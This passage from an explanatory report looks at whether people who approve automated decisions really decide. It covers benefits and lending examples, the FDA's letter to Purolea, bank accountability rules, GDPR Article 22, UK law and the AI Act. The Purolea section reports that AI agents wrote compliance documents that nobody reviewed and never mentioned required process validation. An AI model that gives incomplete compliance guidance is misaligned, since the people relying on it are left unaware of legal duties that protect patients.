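| Reason given | "No contact, so no good reason for missing appointment" | **No**; the reviewer can only offer a recollection |

Martin's phone bill shows a call on 3 March, but the data field in the imported file shows no contact, so the office can trace the mistake to the booking software. If the office had kept only its current file, and a colleague had added the missing call in April, the file would show both the call and a refusal on the ground that Martin hadn't rung. Patel would then look careless for missing an entry that wasn't there at the time.

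What the approval shows also depends on the options Patel had. If the screen had offered only "approve" and "return to queue", Patel's approval would be weak evidence that refusing was the right choice. But Patel could have asked Martin for a reason, so the 38 seconds are also open to question. They aren't enough to show that Patel was careless, because the summary took only a few seconds to read and nothing in it looked wrong. Patel could also have opened every document in the file without finding the call.

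Even this record doesn't prove that Patel thought about the case. The system can log that a document was open but not that anyone understood it, and the written reason is Patel's own account. People can give a sincere explanation that leaves out what influenced them, such as seeing the draft refusal first.

### When everyone writes the same reason

If officials have to give a reason in every case, many will paste the same sentence, such as "I have considered all the available evidence." They could use that sentence for any file, including one they never opened.

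Writing reasons also takes time away from checking. In the earlier example, an official who had 160 cases a day and spent two minutes on each approval had time for five overrides. If every approval took thirty seconds longer because it needed a written reason, the official would have time for only one override, and the office would correct fewer mistakes.

The office could limit the damage by asking for reasons only when a claim is refused. If 40 of the 160 recommendations were refusals, the official would still have time for four overrides. The office could also ask which fact settled the case and which document it came from, rather than for a general explanation. Patel would then have had to enter "no contact" and name the attendance summary, and Martin would have known exactly what to dispute.

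Stock phrases can still be useful evidence. If an official writes that they considered all the medical evidence, a log showing that they opened none of it casts doubt on that claim. Recording a reason on the day of the decision also prevents the office from waiting until an appeal to choose the explanation most likely to win. But if a language model drafts the reason, that reason is another automated output, and the record should show this.

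### Watching the reviewers

Recording which documents an official opens, and for how long, means monitoring that official all day. Cigna's monthly scorecards show how an employer can use such data to reward speed. Officials who expect a manager to judge them by their times may also adjust how long they keep documents open, which makes the log less informative.

But the same data can expose a bad process. Journalists could report how quickly Cigna's doctors signed denials because company documents recorded it. Logs can also protect workers. The sample record shows that Patel never saw Martin's call, and a log of Fujitsu's changes to branch accounts could have helped sub-postmasters defend themselves.

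An office needs to record the times and documents connected with a decision, but not keystrokes, webcam images or somebody's breaks. It could also keep individual timings away from line managers and release them only for appeals and independent audits, including tests of how well reviewers catch errors. Managers may then take longer to notice an official who approves everything unread. That delay seems acceptable where managers set speed targets, because they could otherwise easily use the timings to punish officials who take longer because they read the files.

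## Who is accountable when a system's output is adopted

J. Patel's name is on the refusal of Martin's disability claim. But Patel didn't write the booking software that lost Martin's call, choose to rely on it, or set the number of cases officials have to finish each day. Several people contributed to the mistake, and each could reasonably argue that preventing it was somebody else's job.

### How responsibility spreads

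Suppose the office investigates. The software's supplier points out that it delivered what the contract specified and warned customers to check important data. The technical team, which connected the booking software to the case files, tested whether records arrived intact but not whether they were true. The business owner, the manager who runs disability claims and asked for the system, relied on those tests. The compliance officer confirmed that a person approved every refusal, as the office's policy required. Patel relied on the attendance record because the office had provided it.

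All five did roughly what their jobs required. But the compliance officer counted on Patel to catch errors in the data, and Patel counted on the technical team to keep them out. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a lost phone call could look like a missed appointment. Australia's employment department had a similar gap when its lawyers and policy team each assumed the other understood the new law on penalties.

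Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the same pattern in finance, where firms typically divide accountability for an AI system among technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. They think this weakens employees' sense of ownership. Someone who feels a product is partly theirs may speak up when a result looks odd, even if no procedure requires it.

The lawyers offer no measurements, but psychologists have studied a related effect called "social loafing", in which people take less responsibility for a task in a group than alone. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer may act as another member of the group, so that people hand some of their responsibility to it. She considers this likely, not proven. If she is right, a second reviewer may protect Martin less than the office expects, because both reviewers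 can leave the checking to each other and to the software.

The law usually makes somebody answerable. The Secretary of State formally decides benefit claims, and the EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. But a minister who has never heard of Martin can't prevent the refusal of his claim. The office needs someone closer to the work who has both the duty and the power to prevent such mistakes.

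### The moral crumple zone

If nobody was clearly responsible for a decision before it went wrong, the person who approved the system's output is the easiest one to blame afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had only limited control over it. She compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

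One of Cummings's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where much of the blame fell on the operators. She counts the control room's displays among the main causes because they were so complex that they overwhelmed the operators.

The Horizon scandal fits Elish's description well. Lee Castleton couldn't see how the software had produced his shortfalls, yet he went bankrupt while the Post Office kept insisting its data was accurate. Cigna's doctors fit it badly, at least so far, because they had the authority to open a file and approve a claim, and the patients sued the company instead of them. In Australia, the Ombudsman criticised both the officers, for not considering whether to cancel payments, and their agencies, and the government is paying the compensation.

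Patel had some control, since asking Martin for a reason would have revealed the phone call. But the office would make Patel a crumple zone if it disciplined Patel and left the booking software alone. Repairing the software and telling officials to ring claimants before refusing them would deal with both causes.

Elish's argument rests on case studies, which show that people shift blame in this way but not how often. The term can also understate a reviewer's responsibility. A reviewer who had the evidence, time and authority to correct a mistake but didn't check deserves some of the blame.

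Cummings examines how responsible people feel before anything goes wrong. She argues that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", putting psychological distance between people and the harm they do. Her main examples are weapons, but she also draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an authority figure told participants to give someone what they believed were real electric shocks. When the supposed victim was close by, 70% refused to continue, compared with 35% when the victim was out of contact.

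Although refusing a benefit on a screen is very different from giving someone an electric shock, an official who never meets claimants may still feel little responsibility for a refusal at the time and then receive all the blame later.

### Purolea's AI-written procedures

In a small company, the person who relies on an AI system may also be the person in charge. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April, concerns a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that the agency inspected in October 2025.

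The company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. Nobody at the company had properly reviewed these documents.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When they pointed out that the law required validation, the company replied that it hadn't known because its AI agent "never told" it. The FDA recorded this as an example of overreliance on AI.

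By not reviewing the documents, Purolea broke 21 CFR 211.22, a rule much older than AI agents. It requires drug makers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients and finished drugs. Paragraph (c) makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote the draft. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI*, therefore sees the letter as the existing standard applied to a new tool.

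Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If it resumes production and uses AI to help it follow manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This covers advice as well as finished documents. The FDA put no responsibility on the agent's supplier. Similarly, it holds a company responsible for its drugs even when the company pays another factory to make them.

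### How much AI contributed to the failures

Purolea had many other problems. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading-bay door that exposed the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes and accepted its suppliers' test results without checking that they were reliable. It didn't properly test certain ingredients for a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved drugs.

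A company in this condition might well have skipped process validation even without AI. The FDA also didn't publish what the owner had asked the agent, so it isn't clear whether the agent gave bad advice or she never asked it the right question. The agency didn't identify specific errors in the AI-written documents either. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who called the material "completely inaccurate", but she was commenting on the letter rather than the documents.

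Hubmayr treats the case as automation bias, arguing that people check a document less carefully when it looks complete and professional. This plausibly describes many reviewers, but Purolea's staff don't seem to have checked the documents at all. Richardson's simpler explanation is that nobody there knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise bad advice.

If she is right, a signature from the quality unit wouldn't have helped much, because someone who has never heard of process validation won't notice that a procedure leaves it out. The FDA partly addressed this by advising Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. There was little doubt that Purolea's owner was accountable, since the letter was addressed to the owner, but the company had nobody competent to do the checking.

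### Named managers in British banks

British financial regulators try to settle who is accountable before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a regulator approves the people who hold a bank's most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

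In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. In 2018, the bank had moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell, had built and run the system, but the regulator held Abarca responsible for not getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready. It's hard to call him a "moral crumple zone", a person who shields an organisation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled, because he had real power over the project and the regulators fined the bank far more.

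The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on the same regime for AI, together with its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) describes a review for the FCA, published in July, that keeps both the regime and the Duty in place. The law firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Managers will probably want that clarification, because a person responsible for software that makes ten thousand decisions a day can't read them all, and "reasonable steps" doesn't specify how many to read.

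### Responsibility for models in American banks

American bank regulators have moved away from fixed roles. Their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, described a "model owner" who was accountable for a model's use and performance within a bank. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new version drops the term "model owner" and the explicit duties of boards.

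The Federal Reserve still considers it good practice to identify the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. It also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get changes made. A reviewer like Patel may have none of these. Its guidance applies to vendors' models too, even if their code is secret.

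But this guidance is weaker than the British regime. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance's definition of a model also excludes much of the software that decides cases. If Dana, the nurse who wanted a car loan, had applied to a large American bank, the guidance would cover a statistical credit score that counted against her, but not a fixed rule that refused everyone with less than six months in their job, because the definition excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also wouldn't cover an AI agent that read her payslips and recommended a refusal, since the agencies left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. They expect banks to work out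 suitable controls for such tools themselves.

### Doubts about approving every output

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider it inadequate for a bank to have a person review every output. They put more weight on keeping someone accountable for the whole process.

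Banks and insurers had already raised the problem with the Bank of England at meetings in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants thought AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would benefit from needing fewer reviewers, but their argument is reasonable given Cigna's batch denials and the radiologists who missed most of the wrong suggestions.

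The FSB has since tried to combine the two approaches. Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the FSB's June draft, which made the board and senior management ultimately accountable for a firm's use of AI. The draft listed six forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision, a "kill switch" and a way for people to contest a result. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, in October, added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", saying that agents don't reason like humans. That also seems wise because an employee can explain a decision and lose their job over it, so calling software an employee makes it easier to forget that a person has to answer for its decisions.

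The FSB's guidance isn't binding. Even if a senior manager were accountable for the whole process, Martin would still need someone to look at his file before the office refused his claim.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Holding people accountable can improve how well they check automated outputs, though the direct evidence comes mostly from a simulator. In an early experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 participants followed wrong automated advice even though they could have verified it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would help by telling some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer commission and omission errors.

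The participants knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, and they worked on the task briefly. An official who has approved thousands of files may hear about a mistake months later, if at all. The experiment therefore supports asking reviewers to explain a few recent decisions every week more than it supports punishing them after a scandal.

Who a reviewer answers to also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of research on human judgement in general, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most self-critically when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone well informed whose opinion they don't know. People who know what the listener wants tend to shift towards it. A reviewer who has to justify decisions to a manager who clearly wants the queue cleared may only become better at defending approvals.

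There is much less evidence on accountability for speed. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards on their speed, but no one compared these doctors with similar doctors who had no scorecards, so the concern is based mainly on incentives.

Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they have to account for how they decide than when they account only for the result, so judging reviewers only by outcomes may lead to less careful review. Outcome measures can also miss errors in one direction. Benefits officials judged by how many appeals they lose, for example, can protect themselves by awarding doubtful claims, because claimants don't appeal against money they shouldn't have received.

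### Assigning the duties for one loan process

The lender that refused Dana could settle most of these questions in a one-page document. Until now, a developer has changed "may refuse" to "refuse", and no one has been responsible for catching the change. The table shows one way to divide the duties.

| Duty | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the six-month rule or a credit-score threshold | Head of lending | Must first see how the change would have affected last year's applicants; developers can't make it alone |
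| Override a refusal | Underwriter | Needs no supervisor's approval |
| Stop automatic refusals | Underwriter, head of lending or technical manager, each acting alone | Only the head of lending can restart them |
| Answer for the results | Head of lending | Includes applicants whose files nobody read and software from outside suppliers |
| Check that the arrangement works | Internal auditor | Reports to the board and holds none of the other duties |

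Dana complains, which gives the underwriter a reason to open a file that the software had not sent her. The underwriter overrides the refusal, searches for similar cases, finds several more nurses who had just changed hospitals, and stops the rule. If the rule has been refusing 60 people a month, she now gets about three more files each working day, which adds half an hour at ten minutes a file. She can manage that while the head of lending decides whether to change the rule. If it had been refusing 6,000 a month, stopping it would create a backlog on the first day, so the lender would need to plan for extra staff before giving anyone the power to stop it.

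The head of lending is accountable for the rule, even though a developer wrote the code. If the supplier delivered faulty software, the lender may be able to recover money under the contract, but it still has to put things right with Dana. A clerk who mistypes a start date is responsible for that mistake, but the head of lending is responsible for a process in which one typing mistake can lead to a loan being refused. The underwriter is accountable for the files she reviews, taking into account what her screen showed and how much time she had.

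This arrangement gives a lot of power to the head of lending, who may earn a bonus for lending quickly and cheaply, so the auditor reports to the board. The head of lending also needs control over staffing and case targets. Otherwise, the lender could blame them for careless reviews when they had no way to give the underwriter more time.

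## Legal tests of whether a person decided

The lender can state in its one-page document that the underwriter decides the files she reviews, but a court or regulator may disagree. Under European and British data protection law, whether a person made a decision depends on what they contributed to it, as well as whose name is on it. If nobody contributed enough, the decision counts as automated and the person it affects gets extra rights, such as human review of the case.

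### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Dana's lender lets software refuse the 250 applicants with the lowest scores each month. If the lender operated in the EU, Article 22 would cover those refusals.

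An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person at the end of an automated process. Suppose the lender hires a clerk to click "confirm" on all 250 refusals. Read literally, Article 22 would no longer apply because a human took part. Dana would lose her rights, even though her application got no more consideration than before. Courts have therefore had to work out how much a person must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

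### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics.

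OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

The Court rejected this argument, which would have meant that SCHUFA made no decision and Article 22 didn't apply to it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling. The remaining question was whether the score affected OQ significantly, which depended on what banks did with it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU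 concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone were treated as having made a decision, SCHUFA would have held this information without a duty to share it, and the bank usually would not have had it.

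A lender therefore can't exempt a score from Article 22 just by pointing out that its staff make the final choice. The Court found an earlier decision, at a stage where no employee was involved, and didn't hold that a bank employee's later refusal was automated. Similarly, Martin's claim was largely decided when the booking software recorded that he hadn't called.

Credit scoring remains possible under the ruling, but only if it falls within one of the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU left it to the German court to examine whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

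### How strongly is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. A different finding could produce a different result. If an underwriter refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, the score seems to determine the outcome. If she refuses 55, it is one factor among several. The Court set no percentage, so a lender whose underwriter refuses 80 can't be sure how the judgment applies to it.

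Even if an underwriter refused 97 of 100 applicants, that wouldn't prove she relied on the credit score, since she might have read every file closely and concluded that those 97 couldn't afford the loan. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether a score plays a "determining role" in refusals that a careful person would have made without it. A lender arguing that its underwriter would have refused anyway would need evidence of what she read and why she refused.

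It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to a lender that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that OQ's case involved three parties, and the gap in protection arose because one company had the information and another refused the loan. A lender that does both can explain its own score. Still, the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who runs the software, so such a lender would be unwise to assume that the judgment doesn't cover it.

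### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which people did review the software's output. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, so they could no longer work through the app. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and Uber maintained that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated and made the decisions themselves.

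A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained how qualified the reviewers were. It treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22. On the same day, it ruled on requests from drivers at Uber and its competitor Ola who wanted to know how the companies used their data.

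In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on how often banks followed the score, while the Dutch judges in the Uber case looked at what the reviewers had contributed. The Dutch test suits cases where a company checks its own software's output, and adding a clerk who clicks "confirm" is less likely to satisfy it.

It also puts the burden on the company to show what its staff did. That seems fair, since a driver in London can't know what happened in an Uber office. But a company could then win or lose such a case because of the quality of its records rather than how carefully its staff reviewed the decision.

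### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22 of the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 it published two proposals to simplify digital law (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other laws, and the Digital Omnibus on AI would amend the AI Act.

The Commission's proposed GDPR amendment would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, someone in Dana's position could argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan when the lender employs an underwriter. The amendment would greatly weaken that argument. It would matter more to lenders than a new definition of "solely", because they could automate openly rather than claim that their staff decide.

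The EU had not adopted this change by October 2026. Members of the European Parliament had submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the Digital Omnibus, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Only the AI proposal had become law, so Article 22 still applied in its original form.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

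The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

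Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can automate a decision that uses such data only if the person explicitly consents to the use of all the data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Martin's disability claim contains health data. If Patel's approval didn't count as meaningful, the DWP would have to show that the refusal met one of these conditions. It could point to the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions, but it would also have to show a substantial public interest.

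Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases in which there is or isn't meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out approvals that take a few seconds, or to declare that a particular kind of quick approval is enough.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer's opportunity to reject a recommendation would be enough to meet this standard, even if the officer never opened the file. Elsewhere, an opportunity that nobody uses is unlikely to be enough.

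### The regulator's draft guidance

The Act doesn't explain how to recognise meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, fills in much of the detail in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
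- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects human involvement in every case. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because an organisation that checks only a sample of its decisions would be making the rest automatically, regardless of its policy.

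Designing the software doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone applies. Nor does entering the data it uses, so the clerk who types in Dana's start date legally takes no part in the decision. The person must also get involved before the organisation applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank automatically decides whether to offer a customer more credit, and the ICO considers the decision automated because an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

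The ICO contrasts this with a manager who warns an employee about lateness. The clocking-in system flags the late arrivals, but the manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue the warning. The manager clearly makes the decision here, but it would be harder to tell if the same manager received 200 flags a week and issued 200 warnings.

Patel's refusal of Martin's claim is also a harder case. Patel saw the entries behind the refusal and had authority to change the result, so Patel might pass the ICO's test despite spending 38 seconds on the case and getting it wrong. The test is whether a person took part in the decision, and someone can do that while relying on a false record. If Patel passed, Martin would still have his ordinary right to appeal, but not the extra safeguards for automated decisions.

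The ICO says that software isn't making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as rejecting payment cards that a business has chosen not to accept. Dana's lender could argue the same about its six-month rule. But the lender's policy was that it "may" refuse people in new jobs, so nobody with authority had decided to refuse them all. The ICO also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with significant effects. If the lender's argument succeeded, Dana would have fewer rights when a crude rule rejected her than when a sophisticated score did, which is hard to justify.

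The guidance isn't final. The ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May, and in *AI and recruitment* the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

Many organisations may be failing the test without realising it. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that many employers using such tools were probably relying on solely automated decisions. We can't tell from 30 employers how common the problem is. But an employer that wrongly believes its staff decide has no reason to offer applicants the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

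### The AI Act's oversight duties, clause by clause

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, rather than testing whether a person made a particular decision. Article 14 covers how the provider designs and supplies the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it.

Neither article applies yet. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, essential services and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU product law. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the amended text of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the article, so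 the oversight duties appear to remain the same.

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Understanding the system's limits (a).** Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight warns against assuming that a system will detect an unusual case and refer it to a person. One of its examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which patients used through a British health service. A regulator raised concerns in 2018 after the software failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A benefits system likewise could not detect that Martin's phone call was missing. Patel could have allowed for this only by knowing that the attendance record sometimes had gaps.

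**Remain aware of automation bias (b).** Overseers must be able to keep this bias in mind, particularly when the system recommends a decision.

Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. An underwriter who sees a score of 620 needs to know what it predicts, such as missed payments, and over what period.

**Disregard or reverse it (d).** Reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system in any situation, and to override or reverse what it produces. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that they have this power in practice. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, and some never had the power. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group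 couldn't change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

**Stop the system (e).** They must be able to intervene or halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. This is straightforward for a machine with moving parts. Halting software that both refuses and pays benefit claims prevents wrong refusals but may also leave people without money, so a benefits office would have to decide in advance which payments should continue.

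Article 14 does require at least two competent people to separately confirm each match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and those authorities are among the most likely to use such systems.

For most other systems, an organisation could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act without anyone examining each case. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so watching a dashboard could be enough. A lender could therefore satisfy the Act and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person who can override a refusal hasn't necessarily considered it.

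### What the deployer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A clerk who can only click "confirm" does not meet the competence and authority requirements. "Support" might include enough time, but the article sets no limit on caseloads and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

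Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Any input data they control must be "relevant and sufficiently representative". Martin's attendance record was relevant to his claim but false, and this clause doesn't mention accuracy.

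Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems in the sensitive areas to tell people that they are subject to such a system, even if it only assists with the decision. Dana would learn that software had a part in her refusal without first having to prove that the underwriter's involvement was symbolic. The Act's separate logging duties could then help her find out what the software did.

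### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority can make an automated decision safer. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight that such policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, reassure the public that an official checks every result, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

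Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. There would be a democratic review before they go ahead.

The EDPS has similar doubts. It rejects the assumption that combining people with machines automatically gives better results, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected software to handle routine adjustments to the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with unusual situations. The software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the pilots, who had too little training and information about it, struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Better training and clearer information might have helped those pilots, so the case supports improving oversight as much as it supports not relying on it.

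The research on reviewers only partly supports Green. The radiologists missed most wrong suggestions, but the child protection staff in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores. His point about evidence still holds, because neither Article 22 nor Article 14 specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

The claim that promising human oversight legitimizes flawed systems is harder to test, because confirming it would require knowing which systems agencies would have abandoned without that promise. Article 14 of the AI Act also provides a good argument against it. The oversight it requires is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so in law, at least, oversight doesn't excuse a badly built system.

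Repealing the oversight rules would also take away a legal protection. The Uber drivers won because Article 22 let them challenge a review that was mostly a formality. The advance approval Green proposes would help future claimants by keeping bad systems out, but a driver who has just lost his income needs a right he can use himself. A government could require advance approval and keep that right.

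### Whether awareness is enough

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a narrower criticism of Article 14, which they believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that its clause on automation bias puts the duty in the wrong place. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and the working environment.

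A provider might also treat the clause as a duty to include a warning. Suppose Patel's software displays "Remember that this recommendation may be wrong" above every draft refusal. Patel would be aware of automation bias, but would still see the draft refusal before the evidence in each file and would still have 160 cases to finish that day, with no extra time to read the evidence.

A breach would be difficult to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval is rarely enough to show that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' working conditions and check timestamps for signs of inattention.

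Experts may disagree about which outputs were wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The provider has promised that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but the employer's reviewer may judge the selection fair. A court applying discrimination law could reach its own conclusion, so it may be unclear whether a reviewer who accepted the list made a mistake.

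Defenders of the Act can answer that it requires more than a warning. Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, with suitable interface tools. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves read "effectively" as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They also think it plausible that Article 26's training and support requirements oblige deployers to address that bias. On this reading, the repeated message on Patel's screen wouldn't be enough, and the office might have to reduce the caseload.

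Parliament and the Council may also have had a reason to ask only for awareness of automation bias. Scientists are still working out what causes this bias in people who use AI and what reduces it, so a law that prescribed a particular screen layout could soon be out of date. Strong measures could also push reviewers into rejecting good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research. This is sensible because standards bodies can update standards more easily than legislators can amend a law, but until such standards exist, providers have little beyond the word "effectively" to help them judge whether a warning is enough.

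### The factors each regime examines

The table covers the law as of October 2026, including AI Act duties that don't apply yet. None of the three regimes sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

| Factor | GDPR Article 22, in the SCHUFA and Uber rulings | UK Act and the ICO's draft guidance | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the output on the result | Central in SCHUFA: the lender must draw "strongly" on the score | The extent of profiling must be considered | Addressed through awareness of automation bias |
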